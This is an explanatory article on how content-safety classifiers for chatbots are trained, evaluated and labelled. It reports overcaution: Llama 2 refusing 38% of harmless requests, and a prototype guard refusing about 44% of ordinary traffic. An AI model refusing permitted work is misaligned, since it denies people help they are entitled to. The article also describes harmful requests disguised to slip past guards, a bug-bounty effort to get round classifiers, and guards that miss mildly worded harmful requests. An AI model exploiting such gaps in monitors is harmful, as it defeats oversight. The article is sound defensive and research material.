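# Training content-safety classifiers and the limits of labelled data for detecting harmful content

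## What does a content-safety classifier do?

A content-safety classifier, or guard, is a program that reads a request to a language model, or the model's answer, and decides whether the safety policy, a written set of rules, forbids it. This decision is called the verdict and is usually "safe" or "unsafe". Companies put guards around their chatbots because a chatbot's training to refuse harmful requests sometimes fails. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two guards that anyone can download, calls such classifiers a long-standing "primary layer of defense" for language models.

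A content-safety classifier only labels text. The surrounding software determines what happens when text is labelled "unsafe". It might refuse the request, cut the answer off halfway or send the text to a slower reviewer.

### Before, after or during the answer

A content-safety classifier can check a user's request before the model responds, or check the model's answer afterwards. These are separate tasks because a safe request can get an unsafe answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), which presented a classifier built at Meta, gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from a zoo. A harmful request can also get a safe answer, as when the model refuses it.

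How strictly a classifier should treat requests is partly a judgement call. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, identifies two approaches in the public test sets. "Prevent-at-source" means blocking a risky request even if the model would have answered it harmlessly. "Trust-but-verify" means allowing borderline requests and relying on the model to answer them safely.

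Chat services show text as the model produces it, so if a classifier checks only finished answers, the user has already read the answer before the classifier gives its verdict. *PGuard* (2026) makes this point in its case for checking during generation. Qwen's streaming guard gives a verdict after every token, a unit of model output about the length of a short word. It flags an answer only when it judges two tokens in a row unsafe or borderline, so that one stray verdict does not stop a harmless answer. Because it sees only the text so far, it scores around two points lower on average than the version that reads whole answers. It is still fairly quick to flag bad text. On 813 answers in which people had marked the first bad sentence, its first flag fell inside that sentence nearly 86% of the time. *SentGuard* (2026) waits for the end of each sentence and releases only text that has passed,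 because verdicts on fragments tend to be unstable and to produce false alarms.

### From policy to verdict

People write safety policies in prose, but a guard needs something more like a list. Llama Guard's policy has six categories, including violence and hate, criminal planning, and self-harm, each with guidelines on what is and isn't allowed. Qwen3Guard's has nine, including copyright violation, which Llama Guard's lacks. If a chatbot reproduced a whole novel, Qwen3Guard could label the output "unsafe" and Llama Guard could label it "safe", and both labels would be correct, because a label is right or wrong only relative to a policy.

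A classifier can learn a policy from labelled examples or take the written policy as input. In the traditional method, according to OpenAI, people label thousands of texts as safe or unsafe under the policy, and the classifier has to infer the rules from what the unsafe texts have in common, without ever receiving the policy itself. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input alongside the text, so developers can change the rules without retraining the model, though OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still do better. Llama Guard also takes category descriptions as input, and developers can change them, so it is a little unfair that OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* lists it among the classifiers with built-in definitions of "unsafe". But changing the categories made little difference on a test set with a different policy,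 where giving Llama Guard that policy's categories raised its score from 0.837 to 0.847 out of 1.

A classifier's verdict is usually based on a numerical score. Llama Guard outputs "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and the probability it assigns to "unsafe" serves as a score between 0 and 1. Other tools score each category separately, so to compare them with Llama Guard, Inan and colleagues used the highest category score as the score for the whole text. The classifier flags a text if its score is above a set threshold. For example, a request that scores 0.42 for violence and close to 0 for every other category is classified as "safe" with a threshold of 0.5 but "unsafe" with a threshold of 0.4.

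PGuard has a separate threshold for each category, and different ones for requests and answers. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) keeps the category thresholds at 0.5, but labels a request "unsafe" if the guard assigns it to any harm category, whatever its general safety score.

### Counting the errors

Suppose someone runs a guard on 1,000 texts that people have already labelled, 100 of them harmful, and gets these (invented) counts:

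| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

The usual measures all come out of this table:

- Recall is the share of harmful texts that the guard flags: 80 / 100, or 80%. The other 20% is the false negative rate.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags: 45 / 900, or 5%.
- Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are harmful: 80 / 125, or 64%. Unlike recall and the false positive rate, it depends on how common harmful texts are in the mix.
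- F1 combines precision and recall into one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives about 0.71. It is high only when both are high.

With a lower threshold, the guard might catch 90 of the harmful texts instead of 80, but flag 135 harmless ones instead of 45. Recall would rise to 90%, and the false positive rate would triple to 15%. F1 would drop to about 0.55, but whether the guard is worse overall depends on what it is used for.

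AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a classifier ranks harmful texts above harmless ones, without depending on any single threshold. The curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A guard with an excellent AUROC can still misclassify many texts if its threshold is badly set.

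F1 has a different problem, because it depends on the policy used to label the test set. Qwen3Guard has a third label, "controversial", which an operator can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On a test set called Aegis, the largest version scores an F1 of 0.914 in strict mode and 0.760 in loose mode. On OpenAI's moderation test set, loose mode scores higher, at 0.813 compared with 0.688 for strict. The results differ because the people who labelled the two sets drew the line between safe and unsafe content in different places.

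The two kinds of error in the table affect different people. If the guard passes harmful content, someone gets what the policy was meant to withhold, and if it flags a harmless text, someone with an ordinary question is refused. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that its own guard passed 15.6% of the harmful texts and blocked 26.8% of the harmless ones, pooled over a large suite of tests. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a set of guards raised the refusal rate by only 0.38% on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Much of the gap between the results on harmless texts probably comes from the texts themselves, since the *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* suite includes harmless texts chosen to be difficult and most of what people type into a chatbot is easy to classify.

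Checking content in two stages can reduce the trade-off. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers with high recall to flag anything relevant, and a slower model then reviews what they flagged. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time, but the user may never notice it.

### Inside the guard

Most current guards are themselves language models, as *Opir* (2026) observes, and they are often large. Zaratiana and colleagues put the leading ones at 7 to 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), against 0.3 billion for their own. This matters because a language model does not look a text up in a list of forbidden words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, typically thousands of them, and passes these through a stack of layers that revise them step by step. The numbers are the model's activations. Zhao, Huang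 and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update for one token at layer *l* as:

h(*l*) = h(*l* − 1) + attention(*l*) + MLP(*l*)

Here h is the token's list of numbers. The attention term brings in information from that token and the ones before it, and the MLP (a small network inside the layer) processes the result further. So by the upper layers, the activations at the word "kill" can reflect what came earlier in the sentence, and the activations at the last token can reflect the whole request. A guard like Llama Guard then converts the final layer's activations at the last token into probabilities for the next token, including "safe" and "unsafe". Qwen's streaming guard attaches a small classifier to the final layer instead of generating a verdict as text.

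That leaves a lot of intermediate computation that the verdict does not show, and researchers have a simple tool for looking at it. A linear probe is a small classifier fitted to a model's activations to test what can be read from them. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · h + b)

The weights w and the constant b come from labelled examples, and σ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The model under study does not change. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the idea and found that, in the networks it examined, classes became easier to separate with each deeper layer. The target can be anything with a label, such as the number of lines in a piece of code (*LPASS*, 2025).

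If a probe at layer 15 separates harmful from harmless texts it was not fitted on, layer 15 contains information that distinguishes them. This result doesn't show whether later layers use that information. Probes are also practical because they take little extra compute to run on activations that a model computes anyway. The production system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) uses a probe as its first stage, followed by a more compute-intensive combination of classifiers.

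A related idea is a direction in activation space. If a token has 4,000 activations, they can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with 4,000 axes. Subtracting the average point for harmless requests from the average point for harmful ones gives an arrow from the harmless group to the harmful one. Zhao and colleagues compute a "harmfulness direction" in this way. Researchers score a new text by measuring how far along the arrow its activations lie. They can also steer the model, which means adding the arrow to the activations while the model runs, and see whether the output changes.

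### Why vocabulary cannot decide

Programmers often ask "How do I kill a Python process?", meaning how to stop a running program written in the programming language Python. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) includes this question in a set of 250 harmless requests that sound alarming. It also includes 200 harmful requests for contrast, in this case one about how to kill a person.

A guard that only checks for the word "kill" will either stop both requests or let both through, whatever its threshold, because the word gives them the same score. Also checking for "person" would not help much, since many harmless requests contain that word. The two requests differ in what is being killed, so the guard has to consider the words together.

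Large models can still get this wrong. Röttger and colleagues tested chatbots rather than guards, and found that Llama 2 with its original system prompt fully refused 38% of the harmless requests. They attributed such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words and phrases.

Guards differ widely in how often they flag harmless text that looks harmful. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports a false positive rate of 4.8% on XSTest for its guard. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested guards on harmless prompts containing words typical of attempts to hijack a model. As the number of such words rose from one to three, the false positive rate rose from 1.8% to 10.6% for a guard called Granite and from 0% to 3.5% for Qwen3Guard. Two other guards raised no false alarms, but a guard that never flagged anything would also raise none,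 so the result is good only if they also catch harmful texts. Using a model's activations to detect harmful content does not by itself prevent false alarms. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), probes flagged between 29% and 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

A classifier can also miss harmful requests because of how they are worded. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested one guard model on mildly worded harmful requests that a chatbot had answered, and the guard flagged only 26% of them. When the experimenters added a direction from mild to blunt wording to the guard's activations, without changing the text, it flagged 91%. A random direction of the same length had almost no effect, but a direction computed only from harmless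 prompts, added at the same strength, raised the figure to 70%. The experiment covers one guard and one kind of intervention, but it suggests that the guard was responding largely to bluntness.

When a guard blocks the Python question, or lets through a harmful request because it is politely worded, collecting more examples of the same kind, labelling them correctly and retraining the guard sometimes fixes the problem. But *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* describes six rounds of added data and a change of training objective, during which better recall on disguised harmful requests repeatedly came with more blocking of disguised harmless ones, or less blocking came with worse recall. So before anyone pays for another round of labelling, it is worth asking what more labelled data would change about a particular error.

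## How is a guard trained on labelled examples?

Developers usually start with a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text. They then use supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model further to reproduce the labelled output for each example. To prepare the examples, someone writes a policy, collects or generates texts, labels them under the policy and puts each one into a fixed format. A training program then adjusts the model's parameters until its verdicts mostly match the labels, and the developers choose a threshold for flagging text.

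The base model seems to matter less than the data. In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several base models on the same examples and found only small differences between the resulting guards.

### One training example

Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, uses a typical training format. Each example contains the policy's categories, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and a description of the output format. The label is the output the guard should produce. For a conversation in which the chatbot suggests stealing a tiger from a zoo, the label is "unsafe" followed by the code for criminal planning.

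Now suppose that an example is a harmful request with the label "unsafe", and that the guard currently gives "unsafe" a probability of 12%. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that "safe" and "unsafe" are the only possible outputs, so "safe" gets the other 88%. The training program measures the error with the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct verdict:

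loss = −ln(0.12) ≈ 2.12

If the guard gave the correct label a probability of 50%, the loss would be 0.69, and at 99% it would be 0.01. The guard is trained to make the average loss across the labelled examples small.

To see how, pretend that the guard's last layer has only three activations at the final token, h = (2, −1, 0.5), and that the weights which turn them into a verdict are w = (−0.7, 0.8, 0.42). Multiplying and adding gives −1.99, and the function σ converts this into 0.12. With this loss, calculus gives a simple rule for changing the weights:

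new w = w + learning rate × (label − probability) × h

The label counts as 1 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe". With a learning rate of 0.1, the change to the weights is 0.1 × 0.88 × h, or (0.176, −0.088, 0.044). The sum rises to −1.53, the probability of "unsafe" rises from 12% to about 18%, and the loss falls to 1.72. Full fine-tuning extends the same calculation back through every layer and changes billions of parameters, each by a much smaller amount. Inan and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.000002 and 500 updates, roughly one pass through their training data.

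Larger mistakes produce larger updates. If the guard had already given this request a probability of 95%, the weights would have moved about one-eighteenth as far. The guard therefore learns almost nothing from the thousandth easy example of the same kind, but a wrong label on an easy text moves the weights far in the wrong direction.

An update also changes the scores of texts that nobody labelled. Say the question about killing a Python process has activations (1.5, −1, 0), which are close to those of the harmful request. The update raises its probability of "unsafe" from 14% to 18%. If the training data also includes that question, labelled "safe", the next update lowers its score again. That update lowers the harmful request's score a little too, but over many passes through the data the guard learns to base its scores more on whatever differs between the two. A harmless example that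 resembles a harmful one is called a hard negative, and much of the work described below involves finding or writing them.

### Choosing the threshold

The trained guard gives each text a score, and the developers still have to decide which scores count as "unsafe". They usually do this by running the guard on labelled texts that it did not train on. If they can tolerate a false positive rate of 1% and have 1,000 harmless texts, they can set the threshold at the eleventh-highest harmless score. Ten harmless texts then score above the threshold (assuming no ties), and the recall is the share of harmful texts that score above it.

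Anthropic used a more elaborate version in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It tried many pairs of thresholds, one for a guard on requests and one for a guard on answers, and kept the pair that caught the most attacks within set limits on false positives. For example, the guards could raise the false-positive rate by at most half a percentage point on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs.

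Hard negatives affect recall as well as false alarms. If a guard gives high scores to harmless chemistry questions, the developers have to raise the threshold to stay within their limit on false alarms, and more of the harmful requests then pass.

### Labels from people

Human labelling is difficult when the harmful content is rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which describes OpenAI's moderation system, reports that only 0.04% of sampled user prompts included self-harm. Someone who labelled 10,000 randomly chosen prompts would expect to find four examples.

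Their solution was active learning, in which the current guard's scores help determine which texts people label next. They still chose some texts at random, but chose others because the guard gave them a high score in some category or a score near 0.5, where it was least certain. In a test with three rounds of about 2,000 new texts each, around 40% of the texts chosen this way were undesired, compared with 3.4% of randomly chosen ones. Active learning also improved the guard's performance more than random sampling did in every category.

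A guard will not select a kind of harmful text that it confidently scores near zero, so such text can reach a labeller only through the random share, which could take a long time at 0.04%.

Markov and colleagues also measured what different sources of data contributed. They tested on OpenAI's own traffic, using the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect:

| Training data | Hateful content | Self-harm |
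|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.417 | 0.063 |
| The same, plus 69,000 curated synthetic texts | 0.551 | 0.086 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled texts from OpenAI's traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 |

The public texts were nearly useless for detecting self-harm in real traffic. The synthetic texts, generated from templates or by a language model, helped with hateful content, where many of them paired a hateful sentence about a group of people with the same sentence about an object. But the largest gains came from labelled texts of the kind the guard would have to classify.

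Synthetic data could also hurt performance. This happened when the team generated twice as many texts as they already had and labelled each one according to what they had prompted the generator to write. They suspected that the noise harmed a model that already had plenty of good examples.

Llama Guard came a year later and used far less data. Inan and colleagues took opening requests from conversations that Anthropic had published, had one of Meta's models write a mix of cooperative and refusing answers, and asked Meta's in-house red team (people who test models by trying to make them misbehave) to label everything. This produced 13,997 requests with answers, and they held back a quarter for evaluation.

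Coverage was uneven across categories. The set had 3,915 requests about criminal planning but only 166 about guns and illegal weapons, and 89 about suicide and self-harm. After the split, about 67 self-harm requests were left for training. The guard presumably relied heavily on what the underlying model had already learned about self-harm, since 67 examples cannot cover many of the ways people write about it.

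### Labels from people and models together

Rao and colleagues used language models to produce most of their data. Their training set is the larger part of a collection called WildGuardMix and has 86,759 examples. About half are requests alone, and the rest are requests with answers. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, helped to write harmful requests across 13 kinds of risk, and wrote harmless ones that either looked alarming or touched on sensitive subjects. The team modelled the alarming-looking ones on XSTest, the set of requests that includes the Python question. They then rewrote both harmful and harmless requests using disguises that real users had tried on chatbots. Without disguised harmless requests in its training data, a guard could learn that every disguised request is harmful.

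For each synthetic request, the team collected both refusals and compliant answers, and GPT-4 checked whether the answers matched the intended labels. Human annotators reviewed a sample of 500.

The most informative experiment left out one source of training data at a time. Without the disguised requests, the guard's F1 on disguised test requests fell from 85.5 to 77.1. Without the 1,888 requests from real users, only about 2% of the training set, F1 fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat, a test set of real conversations. This fits with OpenAI's 2022 finding that a fairly small number of texts from real use can improve a classifier in ways that a great many synthetic ones do not.

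Rao and colleagues slightly overstate their results when they conclude that every component is essential. When they removed the ordinary, undisguised synthetic requests, the guard's F1 for requests rose slightly on their own test set, from 88.9 to 89.8, although it fell by an average of 2.5 points across the public test sets.

GPT-4's terms of use restrict what companies can do with its output, which limits commercial use of WildGuardMix. NVIDIA built a dataset partly to avoid this problem. *Aegis2.0* (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025) describes its 34,248 examples, which are based on requests from existing public collections. The answers come from a model licensed for commercial use. Twelve annotators worked on the dataset, and each example they labelled received at least three annotations.

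The annotators judged whole conversations, so an "unsafe" label could mean either that the answer was harmful or that it politely refused a harmful request. For conversations labelled unsafe, Ghosh and colleagues had three language models vote on whether the answer itself was harmful. Training on these votes instead of the conversation-level labels substantially improved the guard's verdicts on answers. The team also had to add 5,200 synthetic refusals, because the model that wrote the original answers rarely refused harmful requests.

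A guard that NVIDIA trained on this data outperformed a later version of Llama Guard built on the same base model, and did about as well as WildGuard. The comparison with WildGuard is not fully independent, because Ghosh and colleagues chose their three voting models and their prompts by how well the models' verdicts correlated with WildGuard's. So some of GPT-4's judgement probably still influenced the new dataset through WildGuard.

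### More than a million examples and a middle category

Alibaba trained Qwen3Guard on over 1.19 million examples. About 27% are in Chinese and 22% in English, and the Qwen team used machine translation to extend the data to 15 more languages. Labelling that much text by hand would be too expensive. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, several Qwen models voted on the label for each unlabelled text, and the combined safety labels reached an F1 above 0.9 on a smaller human-labelled set.

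Chatbots with safety training rarely write harmful answers, so the team generated them with base models, which have not had that training. The team also wrote pairs of requests with the same structure, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a cake, so that the guard would not treat "make" as a sign of harm. But the guard could still classify both requests correctly by flagging every text that contains "bomb". To teach it not to do this, the training data would need to include harmless requests about bombs.

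The "controversial" label required more ingenuity, since few examples had it to begin with. The team used the fact that the mix of training data changes how strict a guard is. When it doubled the share of safe examples, the resulting model became more permissive and reclassified some borderline texts from unsafe to safe. So the team proceeded as follows:

1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
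2. Train models on A with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that some are strict and some are loose.
3. Run these models on B, and label a text "controversial" if the strict and loose verdicts conflict.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

(The technical report later says that extra safe examples produce the strict model, which contradicts its own preliminary result. The method works the same way whichever is true.)

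A "controversial" label therefore means that a text lies close to the boundary between safe and unsafe for this family of models. People may often disagree about such texts too, but the procedure doesn't measure whether they do. If the strict and loose models misclassify a text in the same way, it will be wrongly labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and not flagged as controversial.

The middle category also inflates the headline result. The technical report gives the largest model an average F1 of 90.0 on English requests, using whichever mode, strict or loose, scored better on each test set. An operator has to choose one mode before knowing the correct labels. Using either mode throughout gives an average of about 86, roughly level with WildGuard's 85.8 and slightly below the 87.0 of PolyGuard, another guard in the comparison.

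### Generating the data from a written constitution

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* removes most of the collecting and labelling of examples. The team writes a constitution, a plain-language list of harmful and harmless kinds of content, and a language model uses it to generate training data. When the policy changes, the team edits the list and generates new data.

The best-documented example concerns chemical weapons. The harmful list includes obtaining or producing the most dangerous chemicals. The much longer harmless list includes school chemistry, cooking and common medicines. It also includes counterfeiting money and hacking into a computer, which count as harmless only because this guard is not supposed to flag them.

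A model that has not been trained to refuse then writes requests for the categories on both lists, followed by harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes accidental refusals. The team then creates more examples by translating the texts, paraphrasing them and disguising them with known methods. These changes should alter the wording but not the meaning. Finally, the team fine-tunes one guard on requests and another on answers. Labelling takes almost no extra work, because the category used to prompt a text also determines its label.

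OpenAI's team tried labels of that kind in 2022 and found that they made things worse. The generating models were much better by 2025, and Anthropic filtered the results. Either could explain the difference. Anthropic's team still warns that refusals and off-topic text in the data can degrade a guard. It also left out one source of automatically generated attacks when training its later system, because the supposedly harmless examples were too close to the harmful categories.

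The guard on answers has to work while the chatbot is still writing, so it needs a score at every token, but each training answer has only one label. Anthropic's solution is to apply that label to every beginning of the answer. For an answer of T tokens with label y, the loss is:

loss = λ × (next-token loss) + Σ BCE(y, p(harmful | first T′ tokens)), summed over T′ = 1 to T

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the two-outcome loss used in the worked example. The first term continues to train the model on ordinary text prediction, and λ sets the weight of that term. The opening words of a harmful answer are often harmless on their own, so the guard learns to estimate the chance that the complete answer will be harmful. In a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, 1.17% revealed harmful information before the guard stopped them.

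Robustness to attacks dropped sharply when the team left out the data generated from the harmless list and kept only a fixed pool of ordinary harmless texts. Adding the data back improved robustness by over 40%, as one would expect when the team sets thresholds by limiting false positives.

Anthropic reports results for two systems with different strengths. The first was a prototype tested in a bug-bounty programme, where 183 active outside participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get it to answer ten forbidden questions. None of their reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, so it was unusable as a product.

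The second system had a longer harmless list, more training data, and smaller models as guards. On automatically generated attacks, it cut the success rate from 86% to under 5%. It added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals on ordinary conversations and increased computation by 23.7%. It did not go through the bug bounty, so the evidence for its robustness comes from attacks that Anthropic's own team assembled. Some of those attacks used methods that were absent from training.

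The guards block people with legitimate technical questions more often than one would expect from the 0.38 figure. They blocked an extra 3.4% of real chemistry-related conversations. They also flagged 26% of a set of very difficult chemistry exam questions, compared with 1.5% of an easier set. Larger guards made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem was probably limited understanding of chemistry.

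### Small guards and guards that read the policy

Most of the guards above write out their verdicts as text. GLiGuard, from the company Fastino Labs, is a much smaller model of a type called an encoder, which reads a whole text at once and doesn't generate any. Its input lists the possible labels in words, followed by the text to be classified. Each token's activations can depend on every other token, so the activations at each label come to reflect how that label relates to the text, and a small network converts them into a score. The scores for "safe" and "unsafe" add up to 1, but the network scores each harm category independently because one text can belong to several.

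Zaratiana and colleagues trained GLiGuard on the WildGuard data. GLiGuard averages an F1 of 87.7 on requests, against 88.0 for the WildGuard model, which has over 20 times as many parameters. On short texts, GLiGuard takes 26 milliseconds, while the largest Qwen3Guard takes 426.

However, the averages don't show GLiGuard's weakness on answers to XSTest requests, where it scores 74.3 and WildGuard scores 94.7. Fastino's researchers acknowledge that harmless trigger words still affect their guard, and they attribute some of its XSTest errors to surface cues. The two guards differ in design as well as size, so the result doesn't show that size alone is responsible, but the same hard negatives evidently helped WildGuard more than GLiGuard.

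GLiGuard needs labels for every distinction it is supposed to make. WildGuard's data lacked the harm categories and attack types it required, so Zaratiana and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to add them. An operator can choose which of these classification tasks to run, but the researchers leave broader tests with other sets of categories to future work.

Operators of OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can skip most of the labelling because the model takes the policy as input along with the text. But a guard has to be trained to follow a policy, and putting the policy in the input does not guarantee that the guard will use it. If every training example lists the same categories, a guard can reach a low loss without using the list.

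Inan and colleagues dealt with this by altering their examples. In some, they removed categories the text did not violate from the policy and kept the label. In others, they removed the categories it did violate and changed the label to "safe", so the same text had different correct labels under different policies. They also shuffled the category numbers. Swapping policies had only a small effect on Llama Guard's score, which suggests that these changes did not make it very responsive to the policy. Ghosh and colleagues found that it helped to add examples of a different task, keeping a chatbot to permitted topics, where the rules change from one conversation to the next.

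Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning a guard on labelled examples works better than giving a model a written policy. Anthropic compared its fine-tuned guards with a larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which received written instructions and up to 32 labelled examples in its prompt. The fine-tuned guards blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary conversations and cost less to run. The gap may well be smaller now, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and had no special training as a guard. But the result is consistent with OpenAI's own caveat that classifiers trained on enough good examples can still do better.

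Even an operator who is happy with a policy-reading guard needs some labelled texts to measure how often its verdicts match what the policy's writers meant. A few hundred may be enough for this, provided the labels are right.

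## How reliable are the labels?

Annotators often give the same text different labels, for three main reasons. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot kindly changes the subject. The people who wrote the policy would consider that answer safe, but three annotators label it "unsafe". The first misread the instructions and judged the user's message as well. The second found nothing in the policy about changing the subject and had to guess. The third understood the policy but believes that a chatbot does harm when it lets a falsehood stand. The dataset records three "unsafe" labels but not the reasons for them.

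Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, call these causes operational failures, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. Better instructions could correct Anna's mistake, and with a clearer policy Ben would not have to guess. Carla's label raises the question of whose view the guard should follow. Clarifying a policy often raises that question too. In Ben's case, someone has to decide whether changing the subject counts as harm.

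### What more annotation can fix

Having more annotators label each text is an effective way to reduce random errors. If each annotator mislabels 10% of texts, independently of the others, a majority vote of three is wrong on 2.8% of texts and a vote of five on 0.9%. But if most annotators misread the instructions in the same way, the majority label will contain the same mistake.

Extra annotators help much less when annotators apply different policies. Suppose 60% of the available annotators share Carla's view. A vote of three comes out "unsafe" about 65% of the time, and a vote of 101 about 98% of the time. The larger vote is more repeatable, but it only measures what most of these annotators think, and a different group might vote "safe". If annotators split evenly because the policy doesn't cover the case, hiring more of them gives a more precise estimate of the split but doesn't settle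 the label.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put these causes into a formula. Annotator *i*'s tendency to label text *j* correctly on occasion *t* is:

Y(*i*, *j*, *t*) = μ(*j*) + β(*j*) + ρ(*i*) + σ(*i*, *j*, *t*)

Here μ stands for the text's true label, β for the text's difficulty, ρ for the annotator's lasting habits and σ for momentary error, such as a mistake made when tired. Where people can reasonably disagree, an extra term, δ(*i*, *j*), stands for the annotator's own idea of the right answer. Averaging over many annotators shrinks σ towards zero, but it only reduces ρ and δ to their averages for that group. It leaves β unchanged because they all label the same text.

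Chew and colleagues tested their approach on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators judged whether one sentence followed from the other, and reviewed the answers two months later. When the consensus was treated as correct, errors varied more between texts than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When each annotator's own later judgement was treated as correct, errors varied more between annotators (1.19, compared with 0.05 between texts). The main source of error therefore depended on which judgements were treated as correct. The task did not involve safety, where personal standards probably matter at least as much.

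### Models as annotators

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators, but the models can disagree with one another. Oesterling and colleagues had five models, two from OpenAI and three from Alibaba's Qwen family, label chatbot answers in the drugs and weapons part of BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. Each pair of models, including pairs from the same family, gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the answers. BeaverTails comes without detailed annotation guidelines, which left much of the policy to each model's interpretation.

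The team then tried to work out which rules each annotator was following. They didn't ask for explanations, because both people and models often describe their own reasoning inaccurately. Instead, they inferred the rules from the labels:

1. GPT-4o lists the safety-relevant words and phrases in the texts. After merging similar ones, the team has 483 concepts, such as "ammunition".
2. Another model marks which concepts each text contains, about ten on average.
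3. A simple model learns to predict one annotator's labels from the concepts alone, using either weights or rules of the form "unsafe if A and B are both present".
4. The team compares the weights or rules for different annotators.

As a check, the team instructed GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference. But on BeaverTails, the simple models predicted the five annotators' labels with only 71% to 83% accuracy (the figure in the abstract is over 80%). The models were wrong about as often as two annotators disagreed, or more often, so a small difference between two sets of rules could easily come from the models' errors.

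The team also applied the method to human annotators, using DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations. Some annotators marked safe answers "unsafe" when only the user had said something harmful, which the team counts as a misreading of the task. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject or asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Safety experts had labelled those answers safe, but the policy did not clearly cover them. Labels also differed between groups. For example, when a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, college-educated annotators labelled the answer unsafe and those with less education labelled it safe.

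The inferred rules show what annotators reacted to but not why. An annotator who labels a whole conversation may have misread the task, or may think that a polite answer doesn't make a harmful conversation acceptable. The researchers have to decide which explanation is more likely.

Most demographic groups considered some conversations unsafe that the overall majority considered safe, and training a guard on majority votes would leave out those objections. Oesterling and colleagues suggest adding the smaller groups' rules to the majority's. The added rules can only mark a text as unsafe, so they would make a guard stricter and would not help people who already find the majority too strict.

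### Relabelling WildGuardMix

In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel part of WildGuardMix, the largely synthetic dataset behind the WildGuard model. They trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the training data, ran them on the rest, and selected requests whose predicted probability of harm averaged between 0.35 and 0.65. Six university students labelled these without seeing the original labels, typically taking about a minute per request. After the team removed unclear requests, 1,275 remained.

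The students' labels matched the originals for 72.5% of the requests. Another 15.2% went from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. There was more conflict over adversarial requests, which disguise their purpose: 18.7% of them went from safe to harmful, compared with 7.0% of the others. (The paper describes these as shares of the requests originally labelled safe, but they are consistent with the overall 15.2% only as shares of all requests.)

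The team deliberately chose requests that classifiers found difficult, so the result does not mean that a quarter of WildGuardMix is mislabelled. Only 225 of the requests had more than one annotator. On those, the students' agreement with each other had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If about half the labels are "harmful", that corresponds to roughly 78% raw agreement, only slightly more than the students' agreement with the original labels. Many of the conflicts are therefore probably over texts with no settled answer.

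The new labels seem somewhat better. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a guard on the same requests with the students' labels instead of the originals, its F1 on held-out data rose from 0.800 to 0.811, a small gain given that more than a quarter of the labels had changed.

### Three guards as judges

Existing guards can also label data for new ones. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, built a dataset of 1.5 million examples involving images, and used Qwen3Guard, GuardReasoner-VL and Llama Guard 4 to judge the requests and answers. The three disagreed so often that the team decided against a majority vote. Qwen3Guard has three possible verdicts and the others have two each, which makes 12 combinations. The team sorted these into five levels according to how often each one coincided with an "unsafe" label in two existing datasets:

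| Judges' verdicts | Requests labelled unsafe | Answers labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimously safe | 2.7% | 6.6% |
| Disputed, leaning safe | 21.1% | 29.8% |
| Borderline | 55.8% | 48.5% |
| Disputed, leaning unsafe | 84.7% | 76.9% |
| Unanimously unsafe | 96.5% | 96.6% |

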